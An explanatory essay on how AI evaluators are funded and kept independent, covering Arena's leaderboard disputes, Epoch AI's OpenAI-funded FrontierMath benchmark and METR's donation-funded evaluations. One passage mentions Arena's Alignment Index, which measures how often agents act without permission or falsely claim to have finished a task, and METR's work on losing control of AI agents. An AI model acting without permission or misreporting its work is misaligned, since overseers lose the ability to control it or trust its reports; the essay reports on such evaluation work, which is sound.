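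Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) shows how much upkeep the leaderboard takes. New votes favored the answer on the left and models from the same company as the earlier answers in the chat, so Arena had to add terms to its formula to correct for both. It also removes votes from people who try to make a model reveal its name, and discards many repeated questions. The company adds new models several times a week, which the Open LLM Leaderboard's small team would have found very hard. But readers who compare scores from different years have to account for a long list of changes. Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes* (2026) lists another revision of the rankings for AI agents in November.

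### Why Yupp closed

Yupp tried a similar business. It opened to the public in June 2025, offered free answers from more than 500 models, and gave users credits for saying which answers they preferred. According to the newsletter Failory, it had raised $33 million, signed up over 1.3 million users, and was selling access to its data to several AI labs. On March 31, 2026, it announced that it was shutting down.

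Yupp's founder, Pankaj Gupta, said the company hadn't achieved a strong product-market fit, meaning that too few customers wanted what it sold (Telecomlive's *A16z-backed Yupp AI shuts down operations; here is why*). According to Infinity Compliance, he also wrote that it was better to admit early that something wasn't working, and that the company would return its remaining money to investors.

Yupp closed before it ran out of money. Its investors presumably wanted a company that could grow very large, so a modest but steady service wouldn't have been enough. A nonprofit with the same money left might have kept going for years. Yupp gave its users about two weeks to download their data, more notice than Meta gave the users of Papers with Code.

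Arena seems to have a direct competitor, although The Next Web concluded that it had none left. Design Arena also sells private evaluations to leading AI developers, and Sacra estimates that its annualized revenue reached $60 million in July 2026. Developers who are unhappy with Arena can therefore take at least some of their business elsewhere.

### *The Leaderboard Illusion*

In early April 2025, Arena had a public dispute with Meta, which had submitted a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model customized to please human voters. Arena said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the model was customized. Arena also released more than 2,000 of the contests for people to inspect and promised to update its rules.

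Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, accused Arena of favoring a few large developers. They had gathered data on two million contests and 243 models from 42 developers. From January to March 2025, they also collected contests from the site and asked the unnamed models which company had made them. If a model kept naming the same company, they attributed it to that company.

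They found 27 private versions that appeared to come from Meta, all in March, shortly before it released Llama 4. Google had ten. A developer could test many versions this way, publish the one with the best score and keep the other scores secret. The attributions are approximate because a model can be wrong about its maker, but a few mistakes wouldn't change the overall pattern.

The large developers' models also appeared more often. On their busiest days, individual models from Google and OpenAI took part in up to 34% of contests, while the maximum for Reka, a startup, was 3.3%. Each appearance gives the developer another question from a real user. Google received an estimated 19.2% of the data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%.

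Eight of the 13 authors worked at Cohere, a developer that competes on the leaderboard. They disclosed this and said they started investigating after one of Cohere's models seemed to appear too rarely. They had a clear interest in the result, but Arena doesn't deny the central fact that developers could test several versions of a model privately.

### The advantage of testing 27 versions

Private testing can raise a developer's score even if none of its versions is better than the others. Suppose a developer submits 27 equally good versions, and different people vote on each. Each score has a random error with a standard deviation, or typical size, of σ. If the errors follow a bell curve, the highest of the 27 scores will be about 2σ too high on average, compared with about 1.5σ for the highest of ten and about 0.6σ for the higher of two.

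The size of σ depends on the number of votes. In close contests without ties, the typical error in a model's share of wins is 50 percentage points divided by the square root of the number of votes, or about 1.6 percentage points with 1,000 votes. Each percentage point corresponds to about seven Arena points, so σ is about 11 points.

| Votes for each version | Typical error, σ | Average excess for the best of 27 |
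|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 11 points | 22 points |
| 3,000 | 6 points | 13 points |
| 10,000 | 3.5 points | 7 points |

An extra 22 points would make a model appear to win 53% of contests against an equal opponent instead of 50%. That difference is small, but models ranked near each other on the leaderboard are often this close. Singh and her co-authors submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069. Four other models ranked between them.

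Arena replied, correctly, that the margins of error, about 20 points either way, overlapped. The experiment shows that a developer allowed to keep the better of two scores could gain several places by luck, but it doesn't show that anything was wrong with the scoring.

Now suppose some versions really are better than others, so that the true scores of the 27 versions have a standard deviation of 20 points, and σ is still 11. The measured scores will have a standard deviation of about 23, the square root of 20² + 11². On average, the highest measured score will be 46 points above the developer's average. About 35 of those points will be real and 11 will be luck.

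Arena is therefore right that private tests help developers find versions that people prefer. But a competitor that submits only one version has to choose it without those tests, and could rank lower even if its models are equally good on average. The 35 points also show only that Arena's users prefer the chosen version, and a developer can aim directly for that preference, as Meta did with its customized Llama 4.

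The paper's own estimate of the advantage is less reliable. Its summary gives a gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions, but the main text gives about 50 points from 20. Both figures come from a simulation whose result depends heavily on how much the versions differ, which the researchers had to assume. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* put the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. This is close to the calculated gain for equally good versions, but it leaves out the benefit of choosing a better version.

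The effect of luck also shrinks as new people vote. If a version starts with 1,000 votes and a score 22 points too high, another 2,000 votes will reduce the excess to about seven points. Discarding the votes from the private test would remove it completely. Arena has sometimes discarded old votes. In July 2026, it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards using only votes from that month. But the error is largest before the new votes arrive, which is when developers announce their rankings.

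### Arena's answers and its new rules

The table compares the main charges against Arena with its replies and later rules. The rules come mostly from *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, Arena's policy in October 2026.

| Charge | Arena's reply in 2025 | Later rule |
|---|---|---|
| A few developers could test many versions privately and publish only the best | Any developer could do so if Arena had capacity, and the rules for unreleased models had been public since March 2024 | Still allowed, with no stated limit. Only the developer gets the private results. Scores are "preliminary" until enough people vote after the release |
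| Large developers' models appeared more often | Arena showed the best models more often to give users a better experience | Public models usually have an equal chance, with exceptions. The formula gives less weight to models that appear often |
| Open models received too little data | Open models had a 40.9% share, far more than the paper claimed | No rule on equal shares. Developers still receive conversations from their private tests |
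| Arena had quietly retired 205 models but listed only 47 | It would mark retired models more clearly | A public list since June 2025 |
| Training on Arena data greatly improved a model's results | The experiment used 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, not Arena's voters | No specific rule |

The two sides reported similar shares for open models and disagreed mainly about whether that share was fair. Arena disputed a figure of 8.8%, which it said left out models such as Llama, and put the share at 40.9%. The paper gives 8.9% for fully open-source models and 29.7% for open-weight ones, or 38.6% in total.

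The criticism of how Arena retired models is strongest on secrecy. Arena had retired 80% of companies' private models, 88% of open-weight models and 89% of open-source ones, a smaller gap than the paper's summary suggests. But retirement can also distort scores. English questions fell from over 80% of the total in April 2023 to nearly half by January 2025. A model retired early might have done much better or worse on the newer questions, and the Bradley–Terry model can't account for that.

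Singh and colleagues tested the effect of training on Arena data with three copies of a small model. The copy trained without Arena data beat a version of Llama 23.5% of the time on questions taken from Arena. The copy trained on 70% Arena data won 49.9% of the time, but scored slightly lower on a general knowledge test. Arena was right that no people voted in this experiment, so nobody should expect the same gain on the leaderboard. But results on these questions usually match Arena's rankings closely, and about 7% of the questions from December 2024 appeared again, word for word, the next month. A developer with many recent questions therefore probably has an advantage.

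Singh and her co-authors wanted Arena to publish the score of every version and limit each developer to perhaps three private versions at a time. Arena has done neither, but it did adopt a rule that developers who want a leaderboard score before a model's official release must confirm in writing that the public will get the same model. That rule would have helped with Llama 4. Arena also says it won't stop testing a public model once it has started, so a developer can't avoid a bad result by cancelling the test. Developers can still withdraw an unreleased model partway through a test.

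### Whether reputation keeps Arena honest

LMArena promised to "always be a neutral, open, community-driven space" when it announced its first investment. It has a good commercial reason to keep that promise. Sacra's *Perception of Bias From Paid Campaigns* argues that the business works only if people believe nobody can buy a place on the public leaderboard. If they stopped believing it, developers would have little reason to advertise their rankings, and Arena might lose users as well as customers.

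Developers also watch one another. If Arena gave Google extra points, OpenAI would have a reason to complain and enough money to investigate. Arena's quick response to the Llama 4 dispute and its rule changes after *The Leaderboard Illusion* suggest that it worries about its reputation.

But competition among developers offers much less protection against a bias that helps all the large ones. Google and OpenAI are unlikely to object to a rule that benefits them both at the expense of a university lab, and the lab isn't a major customer. Singh and her co-authors described roughly this pattern. Such a bias can't hurt a company's reputation until someone notices it, and they discovered this one by collecting data from the site for months, after Cohere's own submissions had made them suspicious.

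Even public criticism may not hurt Arena's business much. Arena announced that it had raised $100 million within weeks of the paper criticizing it, and its valuation has since increased about fivefold. Perhaps customers thought it had answered the charges well enough. They may also have cared more about getting useful data than about whether the public ranking was fair to smaller developers.

A likely reason for the practices in *The Leaderboard Illusion* is that Arena needed the newest models to attract users, and the large developers had the most to offer. Arena therefore depended on them for access even before it had any customers. Paid evaluations didn't cause the practices, because Arena sold none until September 2025, and the paper's data ended that April. Sponsorship doesn't explain them well either, since Google was on the 2024 list of sponsors but Meta and OpenAI weren't.

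Arena has another reason to please the developers it ranks when they are also paying customers. These customers could ask for priority when Arena lacks the capacity to test every version, or press for scoring methods that suit their models. Arena's October 2026 policy has no rule about either, and doesn't require it to disclose which developers on the leaderboard are customers.

A scoring change can help some companies even when Arena has good reasons for it. One of Arena's measures for AI agents used to count only how well a model fixed a mistake after a user corrected it. In September 2026 Arena started giving credit for avoiding the mistake, and said this would better reflect the strengths of the newest frontier models. The change is sensible, since the old measure gave careless models more chances to score. It also probably helped some of Arena's best customers. Arena explained the new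 method publicly, but outsiders can't tell whether any customer asked for it.

The pressure may increase as Arena moves into safety evaluation. Its Alignment Index, launched in October 2026, measures how often agents act without permission or falsely claim to have finished a task. A bad result could embarrass a developer much more than dropping a few places in a ranking for pleasant conversation.

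Outsiders could check for favoritism more easily if they had all the votes. In mid-2025, LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* promised to release 100% of the votes behind the public leaderboard so that anyone could reproduce it. By April 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) offered only "a fraction" of the site's data, and the October policy kept that wording. Arena may still be publishing every vote and withholding only the conversations, but it no longer promises to release all the votes. If it withholds some, people will have to trust its calculations, and it now has more reason than before to please the companies it ranks.

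## Epoch AI and FrontierMath, a benchmark paid for by a developer

OpenAI was involved in FrontierMath before the public had heard of the benchmark, whereas Arena began charging developers only after its leaderboard had become popular. OpenAI paid for the FrontierMath problems, owned them, and cited its score on them when it announced a new model. Epoch AI, the nonprofit that made FrontierMath, collects data about AI and tests models. It began in 2021 as a group of volunteers, according to its *Making sense of AI*.

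FrontierMath is a set of unpublished mathematics problems, many of which would take a specialist hours or days. Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) announced it in *FrontierMath* on November 8. More than 60 mathematicians had contributed, and none of the six leading models Epoch tried solved more than 2% of the problems. The answers are large numbers or complicated mathematical objects, so a computer can grade them and a model has less than a 1% chance of guessing correctly.

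### What OpenAI paid for

The investor Nat Friedman funded a pilot of FrontierMath. Epoch AI then approached several possible funders and reached an agreement with OpenAI, which contributed technical expertise as well as money. Epoch's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* describes the terms. OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had access to the solutions. Epoch could test any company's models on the problems and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

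That condition gave OpenAI an advantage over other developers, which couldn't study the problems. It also means that if Epoch closed, it would need OpenAI's agreement to pass the problems to another evaluator. By contrast, anyone could legally reuse the data from Papers with Code after Meta closed it.

As one limit on OpenAI's access, Epoch was preparing a holdout set of 50 problems whose solutions it would keep to itself, so it could check OpenAI's scores independently. OpenAI would still own these problems and see the questions.

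Epoch also needed permission to name OpenAI publicly. It asked before the November announcement but got permission only shortly before December 20, when OpenAI announced its o3 model and said the model had solved more than 25% of the problems. Epoch then updated its paper to thank OpenAI for its support, but didn't explain that OpenAI owned the problems and had the solutions. Readers therefore learned of OpenAI's support six weeks after the November announcement, and what OpenAI had received in return about a month later.

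The original announcement's web page still has its November date but now includes a statement of OpenAI's rights. Epoch must have added the statement later, since it couldn't name OpenAI in November. Someone who finds the page today could easily think Epoch had disclosed everything from the start.

### The complaint and the apology

In January 2025 an Epoch contractor complained online that many of the mathematicians hadn't known about OpenAI's role. They had followed strict rules to keep their problems secret, and many apparently assumed that only Epoch would have them. Some might have refused to take part if they had known a developer would get their work.

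Meyer (2025), in *'Manipulative and disgraceful': OpenAI's critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*, reported that Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, had apologized and said the contract prevented Epoch from disclosing the funding earlier. Besiroglu confirmed that OpenAI had "a large fraction" of the problems and solutions, but said the company had verbally agreed not to train models on them.

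Outsiders couldn't check this unwritten promise, and it covered only part of the problem. A developer with the answers can test dozens of experimental models on the benchmark and keep the methods that score best, without training on any of its problems. Its scores will then rise partly because it has tuned its methods to this benchmark. Epoch's later statement doesn't mention the promise. Meyer asked OpenAI whether it had used its access in training o3, but the company hadn't replied when the article appeared.

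Besiroglu had said that the contract barred Epoch from revealing who was paying, but according to the later statement, Epoch could have told contributors that an AI company was sponsoring their work. Both can be true if the contract protected only OpenAI's name. In that case, the contract doesn't excuse Epoch's failure to tell every contributor the most important fact from the beginning, that an AI company was paying.

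Epoch's description of the holdout set also changed. Besiroglu wrote as if the set already existed. But The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reported that Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, said Epoch was still developing the set and couldn't vouch for o3's score until the set had been used. The official statement confirmed that the set wasn't finished. So when OpenAI announced its score, Epoch had no completed holdout set to check it with.

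Epoch had editorial independence over the scores it published, but not over information readers needed to interpret them. It has since promised to tell contributors about industry funding and data access before they take part. It now discloses on its benchmark pages that OpenAI provided funding and has exclusive access to some of the problems.

### What is known about o3's score

The secrecy gave people a reason to doubt o3's score, but it isn't evidence that OpenAI cheated. Glazer thought OpenAI had reported the score accurately.

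In April 2025, Epoch tested the public version of o3, which scored about 10%, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3*. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* gives several possible reasons for the gap between this score and OpenAI's. OpenAI may have given the model better tools or more computing time, and OpenAI used an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch used 290. The models may also have differed. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs another benchmark, said that the released versions of o3 were smaller than the one it had tested before the release (*Nobody's Perfect OpenAI o3 o4 Reasoning Models Have Some Kinks*).

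The change of problems probably explains only part of the gap. A score of 25% on 180 problems means 45 correct answers. If o3 had solved those 45 again and failed all 120 newer problems, it would still have scored 15% on the full 300.

A result on the holdout set would be more useful, but *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* reports that none was public in March 2025. Epoch doesn't appear to have published one for o3 since.

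Epoch AI has published such results for later OpenAI models. By the time it published them, Epoch had named the original 300 problems Tiers 1–3 and added Tier 4, a set of 50 harder problems that OpenAI also commissioned. The table combines figures from Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*.

| Model | Problems | Score where OpenAI had the solutions | Score where it didn't |
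|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Tier 4 | 18% of 28 | 50% of 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |

In Tier 4, both models did better on the problems OpenAI didn't have, which is the opposite of what cheating would produce. Those problems may simply have been easier. In Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro did 10 percentage points better where OpenAI had the solutions, but the holdout set is too small for this to mean much. The typical random error in the difference between two scores is

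√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

where p is the share of problems solved and n is the number of problems. Here it comes to about 7.5 percentage points, so the difference would have to reach about 15 points to be statistically significant by the usual standard. OpenAI could have gained several points from its access without this test revealing it.

The Tier 4 holdout set is better designed because it hides the questions as well as the solutions. In Tiers 1–3, OpenAI has all the questions, so it could in principle pay mathematicians to solve the ones whose answers it lacks. These later results also can't settle whether OpenAI's access helped o3.

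### Errors in 42% of the problems

FrontierMath needed much more maintenance than Epoch expected. When Besiroglu and his co-authors announced it, mathematicians had rechecked a random sample of the problems and found errors in about 1 in 20. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reported known errors in 2% of the problems and assumed an error rate of 10% to be cautious.

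Both estimates were far too low. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that a review using AI had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. People then checked the results, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* gave the final figure of 42% on June 12:

| | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 |
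| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 338 |

Epoch corrected or removed 147 of the 350 problems. The first reviewers probably missed so many errors partly because solving a problem from scratch could take them days, so they may have relied on the author's reasoning. AI models couldn't help in 2024 because they solved almost none of the problems. By 2026 they could solve many, and when a strong model repeatedly got a different answer from the official one, people had a reason to recheck the problem.

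The errors made models look much weaker than they were. If every error caused the right answer to count as wrong, a perfect mathematician would have scored 58%, so GPT-5.4 Pro's score of 50% on Tiers 1–3 may have been close to the maximum.

They also undermined Epoch's October 2025 analysis, which concluded that about 20% of the problems were probably beyond the models of the time. Those models had together solved 57% of the problems at least once. If most of the faulty problems were impossible to answer correctly, the models had already solved nearly every problem that could be solved.

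However, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported similar model rankings on version 2, with higher scores for every model. The original version of FrontierMath was therefore mostly reliable for comparing models, but it misled people who used it to judge how much mathematics was still too hard for AI.

Epoch AI's *Funders* lists OpenAI as a client for a "FrontierMath Data Audit" in 2026, presumably the one that led to version 2. OpenSSL's customers rarely paid anyone to review old code, so it is encouraging that OpenAI, as the benchmark's owner, appears to have paid for this work. But a developer that pays to correct a test of its own models could also press for favorable decisions on doubtful answers. There is no sign that OpenAI did, and Claude Fable 5, from its competitor Anthropic, led both parts of version 2 at launch.

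### Replacing FrontierMath

Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on FrontierMath's Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4. By September 2026 models had reached 94% on the benchmark, according to Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), so it is nearly saturated. HLF Foundation's *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning Benchmarks* reported that when the best score was 50%, the team expected saturation to take another year or two. Some of the rise since then came from correcting errors in the problems rather than from better models.

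Reasoning benchmarks have usually had text-only tasks that are easy to grade, take experts only hours, and are easier for experts than for AI. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) argues that this formula no longer works and that new benchmarks must give up at least one of these features. They will therefore take more time and money.

Epoch has given up the last feature in two new benchmarks made of problems that no human has solved. For the first, according to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, mathematicians propose problems whose solutions a computer can check, such as finding an object with certain properties. Each problem needs its own checking program, or verifier. Epoch removes a problem once a model solves it, so the benchmark constantly needs new ones. Epoch estimates that 10% to 40% of the problems have no solution of the kind it asks for.

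Epoch alone owns this benchmark, and anyone can buy access to the verifiers. That is a clear improvement on the original agreement, since OpenAI can't keep its competitors out. But as of July 2026 OpenAI was the only buyer, so it was again covering part of the main cost, which is paying mathematicians.

The second benchmark consists of 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* requires models to write each proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Epoch therefore no longer needs an answer key, although somebody must still translate each problem into Lean correctly. In the first test, GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of the problems and four other models solved none.

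Each model had a budget of up to $300 per problem, or $20,400 for all 68, so testing five models could cost more than $100,000. The problems and testing software are public, so Epoch doesn't have to keep them secret, and another group could take over the benchmark without a developer's permission. But Epoch also has no exclusive access to sell, so donations may have to cover more of the cost.

### Where Epoch's money comes from

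Epoch depends far more on one donor than on OpenAI. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has supported it since 2022. An early Epoch report mentions a single grant of $1.96 million and a staff of 13, some of them part-time. Epoch AI (2026) reported 21 full-time staff and spending of $5 million in 2025, 70% more than the year before.

The list of donations on Epoch AI's funding page runs from June 2022 to October 2026. Adding up those with stated amounts gives these totals:

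| Donor | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $47,845,707 | 95.6% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $646,000 | 1.3% |
| Jaan Tallinn | $600,000 | 1.2% |
| Likith Govindaiah | $400,000 | 0.8% |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | $200,000 | 0.4% |
| Sentinel Bio | $165,000 | 0.3% |
| Girish Sastry | $100,000 | 0.2% |
| Carl Shulman | $100,000 | 0.2% |
| **Total** | **$50,056,707** | **100%** |

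One grant of $22.7 million in October 2026 makes up almost half of Coefficient Giving's total. Without that month's donations, its share would still be 93%, so the dependence predates the grant.

Coefficient Giving's true share of Epoch's income is lower than 96%, because the list leaves out donations under $70,000 and gives no amounts for contracts or for a donation from Schmidt Sciences. If the missing money came to $5 million, the share would be 87%, and at $10 million it would be 80%. The missing money would have to exceed $45 million for the share to fall below half, which is hardly plausible for an organization that spent $5 million in 2025.

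Epoch raised $10.3 million from donors and clients in 2025. Coefficient Giving's listed grants that year came to $8.57 million, or 83% of the total, and other listed donations came to about $1.4 million. That leaves roughly $350,000 for all contracts, small gifts and the donation from Schmidt Sciences. Contracts may have brought in more than that remainder suggests if Epoch counted only the part of a multi-year grant that arrived in 2025.

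### Working for the companies it tests

Epoch's clients include OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, all of which release models that it tests. It has also worked for the British government, the EU AI Office and investment firms. Before accepting a job, Epoch considers factors such as whether it will have full editorial independence over anything it publishes, whether the work will be public, and whether the client makes important decisions about AI. It leaves some work unpublished, for instance when advising governments on sensitive topics. It tries to charge at least as much as industry consultants so that donors don't subsidize its clients.

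These are Epoch's own rules, and no outside body enforces them. But the terms of one job for xAI were much better than those for FrontierMath. According to Epoch AI, xAI paid it to test Grok 4 in 2025 and provided computing credits, but Epoch signed no confidentiality agreement and promised to publish the results whatever they were. It then published a score of 2% on Tier 4 and disclosed that technical failures had affected 8 of the 48 problems.

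Epoch also invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor stocks. It argues that any gains would give it more money in situations where its work matters most. This makes some sense, since an AI boom would probably raise its staff and computing costs. But it also gives Epoch a small financial interest in the success of an industry it forecasts, and its funding page doesn't list the stocks or the amount invested. A single benchmark score is unlikely to move a share price. Epoch's reports on data centers and chip demand are a greater concern, because investors use them. Publishing the holdings, or investing only in broad index funds, would reduce the conflict.

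### One donor or several clients

Depending on Coefficient Giving is better for the credibility of Epoch's scores than depending on developers. Coefficient Giving doesn't release models, so it has no obvious reason to punish Epoch for giving one a bad score. It could have one if its backers owned shares in a developer, the kind of tie that Bak-Coleman has criticized. But an evaluator that earned most of its income from OpenAI would face pressure over its scores with every test.

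Coefficient Giving also lets Epoch decide how to spend most of the money. Only about $3.4 million of its grants to Epoch, or 7%, was for specific purposes such as computing or tracking data centers. Epoch can use the rest for maintenance that no client would pay for.

A donor can still influence which subjects an evaluator studies. Coefficient Giving has a practical reason to keep funding Epoch because it uses Epoch's research to estimate how soon advanced AI will arrive, a question that affects its own grants. This relationship could also lead Epoch to favor questions that interest the donor over those that matter more to a school or a hospital, even if nobody asks it to.

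The greater danger is to continuity. If the 2025 figures are roughly right, losing every client would have cost Epoch income equal to at most about 7% of its spending that year. Without Coefficient Giving, it would have raised about $1.7 million, or roughly a third of what it spent. It would probably have had to lay off much of its staff unless it had large savings or quickly found another donor.

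The October 2026 grant makes such a crisis less likely soon. At Epoch's 2025 rate of spending, $22.7 million would last about four and a half years. But if spending keeps growing by 70% a year, the money would last only about 16 months from the start of 2027.

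## METR, an evaluator funded by donations

Unlike Epoch AI, which works for some of the developers whose models it tests, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) refuses developers' money and relies on donations. It studies whether companies could lose control of advanced AI agents, so it needs to examine models and records that only the companies have. A developer can't cut METR's funding, but it could still hinder this research by refusing to cooperate.

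### From ARC Evals to METR

METR started in 2022 as ARC Evals, a project of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend. Beth Barnes, a former OpenAI researcher, led it. In September 2023 the team announced that it would leave the center, and in December it became a separate nonprofit named METR, according to METR's *Updates*. It therefore began with the kind of host institution that Zach Stein-Perlman wanted for AI Lab Watch.

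METR has also changed its leadership without stopping work. In April 2024 Emma Abele became executive director and Barnes became head of research. By September 2026 Chris Painter was president and testified to the US Senate about incidents involving AI agents.

METR received its first very large donation in October 2024 through the Audacious Project, a program of the conference organization TED that brings donors together to fund ambitious nonprofits. The project raised about $38 million for Canary, a collaboration between METR and the research institute RAND, including about $17 million for METR (METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024)). In the six months to August 2026, METR raised commitments of about $71 million, more than four times its share of the Canary money.

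How long the $71 million lasts will depend on how fast METR grows. METR estimates that its three main lines of work could use a total of about $15 million in 2026. At that rate, the money would last nearly five years. If spending started at $15 million and grew by half each year, the money would last about three years. Commitments are promises of money, and donors may pay them over several years.

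### The money METR accepts and refuses

METR has different rules for different sources:

| Source | What METR accepts |
|---|---|
| AI companies | No money, but free use of their models |
| Employees of frontier AI companies | No donations made by them or at their direction |
| Foundations, other individuals and pooled charitable funds | Donations |
| Governments | Support from Britain's AI Security Institute and a small contract with the European AI Office |

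METR used to be willing to take donations from AI companies' employees, except senior decision-makers, as long as these donations stayed below half of its funding. METR's *Why donate?* now rules out all donations from these companies' employees. The ban also covers donations made "at the direction of" employees, so they can't get around it by asking a charitable fund to send the money.

The old limit was generous. If employees had supplied 40% of METR's income and then disliked one of its reports, they could have caused a crisis without their employer doing anything. Many of these employees also own shares in the companies METR assesses. But the new rule has a drawback, because some of them are rich, understand the work and worry about the same risks as METR.

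The rule is about where donors work and doesn't mention people who only own shares in AI companies. METR's donors include employees of the trading firm Jane Street, technology entrepreneurs, the Packard Foundation and the Pew Charitable Trusts. They look more varied than the donors to Epoch AI, which gets most of its donations from Coefficient Giving. However, METR doesn't list amounts, so outsiders can't tell from the list whether one donor supplies most of the money.

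METR also has a conflict-of-interest policy, under which it promises to reduce conflicts where possible and disclose the rest in any report they could affect. This is more useful than a general statement on a website, because a reader of a report on Anthropic, for example, can see which conflicts matter for that report.

Donors can bias an evaluator too. People who give money because they fear an AI catastrophe may prefer alarming findings, even if they never ask for them. But METR has also published findings that aren't alarming. In one of its experiments, experienced open-source programmers overestimated how much AI tools helped their productivity.

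### Free use of models

METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and these companies have given it free tokens and access to models. METR uses the tokens for engineering and general research as well as for evaluations. It doesn't put a dollar value on them.

Free tokens are worth as much to METR as a cash donation if it would otherwise have bought them. Suppose 25 technical staff each use $500 of free tokens a day, 240 days a year. The tokens would be worth $3 million, a fifth of the $15 million that METR thought its main work could use in 2026. They would probably cost the developers less than that, because the list price of a token normally includes a profit.

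METR could replace some of this help with money. If one company supplied a third of the tokens in this example and then stopped, METR would need about $1 million a year to keep using that company's public models. It could afford that after its recent fundraising. But it can't buy access to an unreleased model unless the developer agrees.

METR could therefore become more independent by paying for the tokens it uses in engineering and general research, and accepting free tokens only to evaluate the company that provides them. Publishing the approximate value of the free tokens each year would take little effort and would let readers judge how large the gifts are.

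Access also affects which companies METR writes about. METR lists six evaluations or reviews of Anthropic between March and early November 2026, two of OpenAI, and none devoted to Google, Meta or xAI. The list leaves out some of METR's work, including its investigation of an OpenAI security incident, but the difference is still large. A company that often cooperates gives METR more chances to criticize it, so someone who only counted critical reports could conclude that the most secretive companies were the safest.

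### Competing with developers for staff

METR's job includes checking companies' arguments that their models are safe. These arguments increasingly depend on details of how the companies trained the models, so METR needs people who could do that training themselves. It has told potential donors that hiring is the main limit on its research and that rapidly rising pay at AI companies makes hiring harder.

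On its *Careers* page, METR promises base salaries "competitive with top AI labs" but gives no figures. It also matches employees' retirement savings up to 8% of salary and offers 21 weeks of parental leave. But AI companies can also give employees shares, which METR can't do because it is a nonprofit.

Even if METR matches a developer's salary, its total pay may not be competitive when the developer also offers shares. Suppose a developer offers a researcher a salary of $400,000 and shares worth $600,000 a year. A researcher who took the same salary at METR would give up 60% of the total. Matching the whole offer in cash for 25 people would cost METR another $15 million a year, as much as it had hoped to spend on all three main lines of work in 2026. The real figures may be quite different.

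METR can still recruit people who care most about the work or want to be free to publish. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) credits donors' support and strong interest from candidates for several hires that spring, including researchers from leading PhD programs and an experienced chief operating officer. METR also gave some of its best infrastructure contractors full-time jobs, which should help it keep its testing software working. Its website now lists at least 25 technical staff and seven people in operations.

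Former employees of AI companies may still own shares in them. Someone with $2 million in OpenAI stock has a personal reason to hope OpenAI does well, however honest they are. An evaluator can ask such people to sell their shares, keep them away from certain projects or disclose the conflict, but each of these measures makes it harder to hire the people who know most or to use their knowledge.

### The terms of the Frontier Risk Report

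Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, the team that became METR tested early versions of it. OpenAI didn't give the testers the final version or let them train the model further. The team worked under a confidentiality agreement and had no right to tell outsiders what it found. METR has since asked people not to describe these tests as an audit.

By 2026 METR could negotiate much better terms. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. Each company also supplied private information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast the company was progressing. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public one about all four.

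The companies kept control over some important decisions:

| Decision | Who made it |
|---|---|
| Which of a company's private facts could appear | The company |
| Whether to tell readers about a particular redaction | METR, which did so only if it thought the missing facts were highly relevant to its conclusions |
| Whether a company stayed in the project | The company, which could leave without any public notice until it approved the use of its private information |
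| Whether to publish the final report | METR, which sent the companies a draft a week earlier and made minor edits after their comments |

METR refused to let companies approve the final report, which was an important gain because some of its earlier agreements had required it to submit reports for approval. METR wrote that it stood by its conclusions, but admitted that the project wasn't designed to hold companies firmly to account.

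The right to leave silently is the most worrying term. METR prepared its private reports before the companies approved what it could disclose, so a company could apparently read METR's assessment of it and then withdraw without readers ever knowing it had taken part. If five companies had joined and the one with the worst results had left, the public report would have covered the other four and made the industry look better than it was. There is no sign that this happened, but the terms would have prevented METR from saying so.

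A right to leave can also influence a report even if no one uses it. METR wrote that its need for good relations with companies affected the project's design, including the silent exit, and smaller decisions such as which redactions to dispute. It avoided inviting obvious comparisons between companies, and it sometimes left out an unflattering claim because it was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

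Leaving out a weak and irrelevant claim is normal editing, but METR would presumably have had less reason to leave out a weak claim that flattered a company. Reasonable decisions can therefore make a report more favorable to companies overall. Few evaluators disclose such omissions, and METR deserves credit for doing so. One reader commented that METR needs the relationship more than the companies need the evaluation. That is probably true for any single report, although a company that publicly withdrew would have to explain why.

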